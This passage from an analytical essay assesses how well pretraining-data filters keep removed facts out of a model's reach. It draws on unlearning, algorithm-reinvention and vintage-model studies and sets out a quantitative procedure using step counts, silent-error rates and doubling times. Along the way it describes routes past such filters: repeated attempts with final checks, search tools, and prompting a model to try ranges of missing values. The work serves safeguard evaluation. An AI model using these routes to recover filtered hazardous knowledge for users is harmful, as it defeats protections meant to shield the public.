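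The answers matter here because the small drop from 33.7% to 30.8% is equally consistent with a leaky filter and with a model that infers the missing facts. A better filter might solve the problem if the original was leaky, but one of the same breadth would achieve little if the model was inferring the facts.

Other participants argued from history that, since people once worked these facts out without anyone telling them the answer, a capable enough model that understands the underlying science could do it again. The argument that a route exists is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us how likely a model is to get through it. The people who found the route had years to correct one another's mistakes. They also had laboratories, and a model without one has to find a way around each step that an experiment supplied.

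Sceptics replied that the claim was plausible but that nobody had shown a model inferring what a filter had removed. Their strongest argument rests on published experiments, which report lower scores after filtering and, where Rathi and Radford varied the size of the model, an effect that grew with size. One participant also suggested that gaps might persist because reasoning in writing may be disproportionately difficult when the whole pattern is missing from what the model has learned. But none of these experiments gave a model the chance to reason at length, so they would have produced no evidence of inference whether or not current reasoning models are capable of it.

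### Conclusions that no document states

A model can also combine information from different documents during training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained language models further on documents that gave the distances between known cities and one city labelled only with a code. Afterwards a model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the documents again. Models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could similarly write a definition of the function. The effect was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

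A model can use a conclusion it drew during training as a premise, which can shorten a derivation. At a per-step success rate of 0.95, a 30-step derivation succeeds 21% of the time. If training has already supplied the results of ten of those steps, the figure rises to 36%. A developer who counts steps only from what the documents state will underestimate the model's chance of success.

*Connecting the Dots* tests a fairly limited kind of inference, in which many documents point to the same hidden fact and the model has to find the one answer that fits them. In a long derivation, by contrast, each result depends on the one before. The experiments therefore support subtracting a few steps from the derivation when the remaining text has a lot of data about the missing fact, as with the solar measurements that reveal the radiation constant. They don't suggest that training can replace a long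 chain of reasoning.

Small traces can have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. This is one of their reasons for filtering individual tokens.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) examined which training data make discoveries more likely. It tested models on results from after their training data ended, and counted a discovery only when a model gave the exact answer. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data occurred only once. The paper extends a theory of hallucination, in which models state falsehoods as facts, because false statements and discoveries both go beyond the training data. A model that goes further beyond its data may therefore produce more of both, and its user would need a final check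 to separate them. An exact match also doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it.

Some evidence suggests that models can fill gaps over short chains. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, cites several studies of unlearning, which is further training meant to erase specific knowledge from a model. After researchers erased some of the linking facts, models could often still reach the target fact through those that remained. The sceptics' claim that there is no evidence is therefore too strong. But these models had once learned what the researchers tried to erase, and Yang also cites work showing that a little prompting or training can bring erased knowledge back.

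### Reinventing an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test of derivation in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made models unlearn well-known computer science algorithms and then gave them programming problems that require those algorithms. For example, a model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm had to find the shortest routes through a network within a time limit. The models could reason at length, run code and revise a solution after it failed.

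Zhao and colleagues chose unlearning because training a new model without each algorithm would cost too much. One participant in the January dispute estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about $20,000, which many laboratories could afford. However, a model that can reason well needs much more training.

To erase an algorithm, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded readable answers containing no knowledge of it. Afterwards, the three models, of 4 to 12 billion parameters, answered an average of 90% to 96% of test questions without revealing anything about the algorithm. Each model then made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model.

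| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Find the stretch of a list with the largest sum | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Find the shortest routes through a network | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Prim | Connect all points at the lowest total cost | 0% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Moore's vote | Find the item that makes up most of a list | 0% | 0% | 100% |
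| Strassen | Multiply matrices quickly | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. All 11 were among the 12 that a programming website rates as easier, and no model recovered any of the six that it rates as harder.

Counting an algorithm's steps is not enough to predict how hard it is to derive, as Moore's vote shows. The algorithm reads through a list while keeping one candidate and a counter. It adds one to the counter when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. Any item that makes up more than half of the list will be the candidate at the end. By step count, this would be among the easiest algorithms to derive, yet the model never found it in 128 attempts without a hint. Given the steps, the model succeeded in all 128 attempts. The difficulty was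 entirely in finding the idea, which tests that supply a plan don't measure.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length, succeeded on 30.1% of its attempts without hints, compared with 6.6% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size that doesn't. A test that makes a filtered model answer immediately could therefore greatly underestimate what a reasoning model would recover from the same data.

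Additional rounds of revision helped less. Without feedback, the models wrote less after each failure and soon gave up. When Zhao and colleagues had the model diagnose its own failed solutions, it explored for longer and succeeded more often, and in one run it arrived at something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the eleventh round. But this feedback did not enable the model to find any additional algorithms, apparently because it helped repair promising attempts but did not supply missing ideas.

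A model that scores zero may still be able to succeed occasionally. If its true success rate were 2%, it would fail 128 times in a row about 8% of the time, yet a user who ran it a thousand times and had tests to check the results would almost certainly get a correct one. Gemma-4-12B recovered Prim's algorithm in only 4 of its 128 attempts without a hint, and at that rate 100 attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. For Moore's vote, the true rate may be zero, in which case more attempts would not help.

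Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, since unlearning may leave some knowledge behind. In another experiment, they left a model unchanged and only prevented it from writing words related to the algorithm's name, and success still dropped by 19% to 39%. Models that appear to be deriving an algorithm evidently draw on memory, and they may still do so after unlearning.

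But the bound could also be wrong in the other direction. A model rewarded for never mentioning an idea may learn to avoid it even when its own reasoning leads there. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping programming problems out of the unlearning data, and they point out that hints restored much of the models' performance. This shows that the models could still write the algorithm when someone described it, but it doesn't show whether unlearning had stopped them from thinking of it themselves. A model trained on data with the idea filtered out would not have this problem. The bound also applies only to these small models, and current frontier models reason far better.

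Yang proposes a stricter version of the test that removes a result together with every statement that leads to it, including paraphrases, intermediate results and indirect routes. The model would then have to derive the result from permitted axioms, and a proof checker or a set of hidden tests would check the answer. But the axioms together also lead to the result, so the tester has to make a difficult choice about where to stop removing premises, which determines how many steps the model has to derive. A test of a real filter should remove only what the filter removes, because a model that fails to derive a theorem from bare axioms might easily derive it from the textbooks the filter leaves in place.

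### Testing discovery on the past

Many harmless discoveries could serve as tests, since people were able to make them, but modern models have been trained on the history of science. One possible solution is to disguise the episode. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in five scientific episodes, one of them involving Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the names left in, but only 48% of the time when they were disguised, which is about the same as guessing.

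The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers, but the individual results fit this less well. In the relativity episode, the model was right every time even with the names disguised. The researchers invented two of the five episodes, so the model could not have read about them, yet disguising the names lowered its accuracy on those from 83% to 25%. The names may have made the explanations easier to understand, apart from any memory of the history. The test also only requires a model to choose between two explanations that someone else has produced, which is much easier than deriving one.

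Vintage models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, so they can be tested on later discoveries without disguising them. Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

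No vintage model has yet given a convincing answer to a question of this kind. Levine and colleagues report how surprising later events are to Talkie, but they don't report any attempt at a rediscovery. Their nearest experiment asked vintage models to write short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after being shown a few examples. Even with 100 attempts per problem, the only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting solution, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a real inference about something absent from the training data, but it took only one step, and the prompt supplied nearly everything else.

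### GPT-1900 and the problem of hints

Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, is the project that aims most directly at rediscovery. Its training includes a reinforcement learning (RL) stage called "discovery RL". According to the description of one version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics reasoning models build on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had published his formula for heat radiation, and Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that relativity would reinterpret. A model trained on both would start only a few steps from Einstein's results of 1905.

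The same description presents the underlying model as trained on text from before 1900. But according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model includes some later data, and Hla trained a separate version without it. That version is a better basis for a test, but it can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so the question and the whole derivation would have to fit in roughly 1,500 words.

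Reinforcement learning can also gradually teach a model the modern answer if the rewards depend on how close its answers come to modern physics. Prompts can give the answer away too. A tester who describes how light knocks electrons out of metal, and then asks what this implies about light, has already chosen the right premises. In the experiments with algorithms, replacing a general hint with a step-by-step one raised success on Moore's vote from 0% to 100%. A claim of rediscovery is hard to interpret without the exact prompts, the number of attempts and a description of how the rewards worked.

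### Keeping the future out

A single leaked sentence can ruin a test of rediscovery, and leaks are hard to avoid because old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some files are misdated. Levine and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove such material, but Talkie can still reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

Liu (2026) gives the most detailed account of the problem in *Lüshi-1840*, which describes a model with 983 million parameters trained on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Because Liang is also a surname, this method dated work by Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained little from after 1644, but it did include scattered material from as late as the twentieth century.

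Liu dated the books again and removed passages containing telltale names and phrases. When he searched for those same markers, nearly all the genuine leaks were gone. But when he searched for markers that the cleaning had not used, he found at least four books that were probably written after 1840, and an old medical text with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. He also tested how well the model predicted accounts of events from before and after the cutoff. It did relatively worse on the later ones, as expected, but none of these tests revealed the leaks his searches had found. A model can therefore produce the expected results on such tests even if its training data included a crucial passage from after the cutoff.

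Training a vintage model to answer questions can introduce modern ideas too. Levine and colleagues used one modern model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by limiting the example answers used to train TypewriterLM to words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words. This is a much stronger safeguard, but it doesn't teach the model to reason at length. Reinforcement learning on exercises from old textbooks, with a program to check the answers, might teach this without exposing it to later science.

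### Too weak to try

A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. Even if no later text leaks into its training data, its failure to work out a later finding is informative only if the model can reason well enough. Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Score |
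|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of the questions probably assume modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between Talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on modern text roughly halved. Poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. They found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from the same text transcribed by people, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

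Vintage models also seem better at recognising answers than at writing them. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, Talkie's base model gave the correct answer the highest probability 44% of the time, more often than a modern model over five times its size. But when models had to write their own answers, as a derivation also requires, the vintage ones could not compete with commercial models.

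Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a larger vintage model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But ChatGPT often got three-digit multiplication wrong, so a vintage model at that level would still fail most long derivations because of ordinary slips.

The radiation law would make a good first trial once a model is strong enough. James Clerk Maxwell published his thermodynamic relations in 1871 and a formula for the pressure of a beam of light in 1873, and Stefan published the fourth-power law in 1879. A model with a cutoff of 1875 could therefore be trained on the premises without the result. It would need one extra step, averaging the pressure over all directions to get u/3, and then the four or five steps of the shorter derivation. The tester could search the training text for the law beforehand and easily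 check the answer. TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 has the right cutoff, but it does no better than guessing on school science questions. It would almost certainly fail, and its failure would not show how well a filter protects against a modern reasoning model.

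## Estimating when a missing fact is out of reach

No filtered or vintage model yet reasons well enough to show directly which removed facts a modern model could recover. Anyone judging a filter today has to estimate this from the number of steps in the derivation, the rate of mistakes and the user's means of checking.

### The procedure

1. State the missing fact and how accurate the answer must be. List the premises of its shortest known derivation and mark those that the filter also removed.
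2. Sort the removed premises. If one follows from the remaining text, add the steps needed to derive it. If it is a measured value, estimate g, the chance that the model guesses it closely enough.
3. Count the steps, n, including the added ones.
4. Estimate q, the silent-error rate per step, from mistakes that the model makes itself on similar derivations.
5. State how many attempts the likely users can make and which checks they can run.
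6. Choose the probability below which the fact counts as effectively unreachable. It is best to do this before the arithmetic, so that the result can't influence the choice.

If m measured values are missing and the model guesses each one independently, a single attempt succeeds with probability

gᵐ × (1 − q)ⁿ.

The probability in step 6 applies to the whole budget of attempts, not to each attempt. Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance that anyone succeeds in 1,000 attempts. Each attempt must then have less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The budget covers all users together, so ten people with 100 attempts each count the same as one person with 1,000. How low to set the probability depends on how much harm the fact could do, which developers can't determine by measuring the model.

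### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter has removed a result in planetary science and four of the premises used to derive it. The shortest known derivation from those premises takes 34 steps. Two of the missing premises follow from textbook physics in three steps each, which brings the total to 40 steps. The other two are measured values, and experts think the model would guess each one closely enough 30% of the time. On similar derivations, the model makes a mistake on 2% of steps and repairs 70% of its mistakes, which leaves an unrepaired mistake on 0.6% of steps (q = 0.006).

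The model gets all 40 steps right with probability 0.994⁴⁰, or 79%. It also has to guess two missing facts, each with a 0.3 chance of being right, so the chance that the whole derivation is right falls to 0.79 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 7%.

A user with 100 attempts and a reliable final check has a 99.9% chance of at least one success if the model guesses afresh each time. If the model makes the same guesses every time, the chance is at most 9%, because in the other 91% of cases at least one of the values is always wrong. A user who suspects this can tell the model to try a range of values, which brings the chance back up. The developer should therefore not rely on the 9% limit, and this fact is clearly within reach.

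Requiring more accurate values would help the filter more than adding steps would. If the answer needed both values to three digits, and the model guessed each correctly once in 100 attempts, about one run in 13,000 would succeed. Even then, 1,000 runs with a final check would succeed 7.6% of the time, still above the 1% limit.

### Which input decides the result

The next table halves or doubles one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The starting figure is 7.1%.

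| Input | Starting value | Success if halved | Success if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Silent-error rate | 0.6% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| Chance of guessing each missing value | 30% | 1.8% | 28% |
| Number of missing values | 2 | 24% | 0.6% |
| Attempts, with a final check and fresh guesses | 1 | n/a | 14% |

The estimate in this case depends mostly on the two missing values. Finding them in an overlooked table would raise it from 7% to 79%. Measuring the silent-error rate more precisely would hardly change it, even after months of work.

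Taking logarithms shows in advance which part of an estimate most needs work. The steps contribute about n × q to the difficulty, here 0.24, and the missing values contribute m × ln(1/g), here 2.4, so the missing values matter ten times as much. At 400 steps the two contributions would be equal, and in longer derivations the silent-error rate would matter more.

In a long derivation, uncertainty about q also changes the estimate. Suppose a derivation has 1,000 steps and no missing values, and q is equally likely to be 0.006 or 0.001. The chance of success is 0.2% in the first case and 37% in the second, an average of about 18%. Putting the average error rate of 0.0035 into the formula gives only 3%. As with a mixture of easy and hard problems, averaging the chances of success is safer than averaging the error rates.

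### Reachable length with and without checks

If no premises are missing, we can calculate the number of steps at which the user has a 50% chance of getting the right result. The table compares one attempt with no outside check, 1,000 attempts with a perfect final check, and one attempt in which a step check rejects 99% of wrong steps and the model retries the rejected steps.

| Silent-error rate | No check | Final check, 1,000 attempts | Step checks |
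|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 360 | 3,400 |
| 0.6% | 115 | 1,210 | 11,500 |
| 0.2% | 346 | 3,630 | 34,600 |
| 0.05% | 1,390 | 14,500 | 139,000 |

Claude Opus 5.5's rough horizon of 83 to 250 steps on specialist physics problems is closest to the second row.

The final check multiplies the reachable length by about ten, and the step check multiplies it by about 100. A developer who knows the error rate to within a factor of two can therefore still misjudge the reachable length by a factor of 100 if they are wrong about the available checks. These lengths are not safe limits, because the user still succeeds half the time at them. With a silent-error rate of 0.6%, 1,000 attempts and a final check, the user's chance of success falls to 1% only at about 1,900 steps.

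The last two columns don't apply if the model repeats a false belief on every attempt. Step checks also don't help when a measurement is missing, unless the check is itself a measurement.

Telling the model to be careful doesn't count as a check. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their running total on every turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process. Majority voting also gave only small gains on this task. Testers therefore need to measure q with the same prompts and checks a user would have.

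### How quickly the answer ages

Call the margin the length of the derivation divided by the reachable length. If the reachable length doubles every D months, a margin of M lasts

D × log₂(M) months.

A tenfold margin lasts about 13 months if the length doubles every 4 months, and about 23 months if it doubles every 7.

Nobody has published a doubling time in derivation steps. The nearest evidence comes from software and cybersecurity tasks, whose length researchers measure by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for software, depending on the starting year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's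 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models alongside ten security professionals.

| Measured by | Tasks and period | Doubling time | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software, since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
| METR | Software, since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
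| METR | Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 33 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 months |

Whenever a group measured more than one period, the recent rate was faster. AISI says that two models released after its February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted, though it can't yet tell whether they mark a new trend. AISI's analysis of METR's software results gives a doubling time of about four months since late 2024.

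The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Errors in the human completion times have less effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for them, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for anyone estimating how a filter ages, because the calculation uses only the growth rate.

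The margin also shrinks gradually. With a constant error rate, a model completes a derivation ten times as long as its horizon about once in 1,000 attempts. If the horizon doubles every four months, the success rate is 3% after four months and 18% after eight, long before it reaches 50%. A developer that accepts a success rate of at most 1% would have to stop relying on the filter within the first four months.

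In the hypothetical example, even a model that never made a reasoning mistake would succeed only 9% of the time on one attempt, because it would have to guess the missing measurement. Improvements in the length of task a model can complete wouldn't help it guess the number, but a search tool, a newly published table or a user with a laboratory would help.

### Will the growth speed up or slow down?

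Some evidence points to faster growth. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of progress at Anthropic, based on internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If reachable length also grew twice as fast, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and a tenfold margin would last less than seven months. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public can't check the estimate.

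*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, argues instead that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a program can grade, and that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

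The underlying data are consistent with both views. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If the failure rate is constant during a task, the horizon grew 1.9-fold in those seven months, doubling about every seven and a half months. Under the log-logistic curve from the earlier comparison (β = 0.8), it grew 3.7-fold, doubling in under four months. The October results fit the log-logistic curve better. With a constant failure rate, success would fall from 46% to 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI measured 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This smaller drop may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

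*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models are weaker at those than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models may therefore improve faster at derivations that a proof checker can grade than at those that depend on choosing good approximations.

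Forecasts in this field often go out of date within a few months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made in early 2026 by someone who now works at METR. It predicted that the longest software horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the record was about five hours. A month or so later, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the forecast already seemed "much too conservative". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate sharply before 2030. It makes sense to calculate an expiry date from the fastest credible rate, and to measure the silent-error rate again whenever a much better model comes out.

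### Why hours of software work are not steps

Converting a published time horizon into steps is a poor substitute for the measurement, because the result depends almost entirely on the inference rate we assume. A 12-hour horizon is 120 steps if a physicist makes 10 inferences an hour and 720 if she makes 60, and neither rate is measured.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took two minutes. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI similarly notes that AI systems fail at some individual tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete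 others that people find hard.

The conversion rate also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models, so a single rate can't be right for both, let alone for physics.

Software also provides its own checks. An agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so its horizon already includes the benefit of something like a step check. A derivation in biology may have no such check, and the table above shows that step checks can change the reachable length a hundredfold. The published horizons are good evidence that reachable lengths grow quickly, but we can't infer from them how many steps a model can take today.

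### How the estimate goes wrong

Several mistakes are easy to make, and most of them leave signs that a tester can look for.

- *The tester measured p on easy steps.* The estimate then makes the fact look easier to reach than it is. In full-length trials, the model succeeds less often than pⁿ predicts, and its first mistakes cluster on the same few steps. This error is less dangerous than the opposite one, but it could lead a developer to abandon a useful filter.
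- *The experts overlooked a shorter route.* The fact then looks safer than it is. The model succeeds more often than predicted, and its correct solutions skip intermediate results that the experts thought necessary.
- *The graders accepted only one route.* Sinha and colleagues warn that realistic tasks can have several correct plans. If graders mark every departure from the reference solution as a mistake, the measured error rate is too high and the fact again looks too safe. The sign is a large number of right answers from supposedly faulty derivations.
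- *The tester counted recalled results as derived.* An ordinary model may remember results that a filtered model would have to work out, so its p is too high. The model states such results with little or no working, and it keeps giving them when a premise changes. If the prompt says that radiation exerts a pressure of u/2 instead of u/3, the energy density should grow as T³, and a model that still answers T⁴ is probably remembering the textbook.
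- *The developer assumed that errors are independent.* This leaves the success rate for one attempt unchanged but can badly distort the rate for many. The tester will find that repeated runs on one derivation nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, and that the wrong answers agree with one another.
- *The developer ignored search tools.* Success then jumps when the tester turns search on, and the logs show the model reading a missing premise, or the fact itself, from a web page. In the invented case, finding the two measured values would raise the chance from 7% to 79% without any improvement in reasoning.

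These errors can cancel out. A p measured on easy steps and an overlooked shortcut push the estimate in opposite directions, so one correct prediction doesn't show that both inputs were right. Testers need to compare predictions with results at several lengths.

### A test on harmless facts

Researchers could test the whole procedure without training a new model or using a hazardous subject. A program would generate small artificial sciences, each with made-up quantities, a list of rules that connect them and one result to derive. No model could have seen these facts. Sinha and colleagues generated their sums by program for the same reason. If exactly one rule leads to each quantity, the length of the shortest derivation is known by construction. Adding rules that don't help derive the result would make the model choose its own steps.

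The test could run as follows:

1. On half of the artificial sciences, measure the silent-error rate with derivations of 10 to 20 steps, and calculate the horizon.
2. Publish predictions for derivations two, five and ten times as long as the horizon, with no check, with a final check and with step checks.
3. Run the model on the other half, using 100 different derivations at each length.
4. Repeat ten of the derivations 20 times each, to see whether the same ones keep failing.
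5. Delete two numerical constants from some of the rule lists and see whether success falls by the predicted factor, gᵐ.

A hundred derivations are enough to distinguish the main theories, because at ten times the horizon a constant error rate predicts about 0.1 successes and the log-logistic curve predicts about 14.

Running older and newer models on the same derivations would also show how quickly the number of steps they can complete doubles, so developers would no longer have to rely on a doubling time measured on software tasks. If that number grew eightfold in a year, the four-month doubling time would hold for derivations as well. If it grew twofold, a tenfold margin would last more than three years.

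Artificial rules leave out much of what makes science hard, such as deciding which approximation to use. A second experiment could therefore train two reasoning models on the same data, but remove all text about heat radiation from one model's set. The researchers would ask both models for the radiation law, the value of its constant and a range of less familiar results, having first recorded a prediction for each. Comparison with the model trained on everything would show how much recall contributes. The difficult part would be teaching the filtered model to reason at length without reintroducing the missing physics, perhaps by using only mathematics and mechanics exercises.
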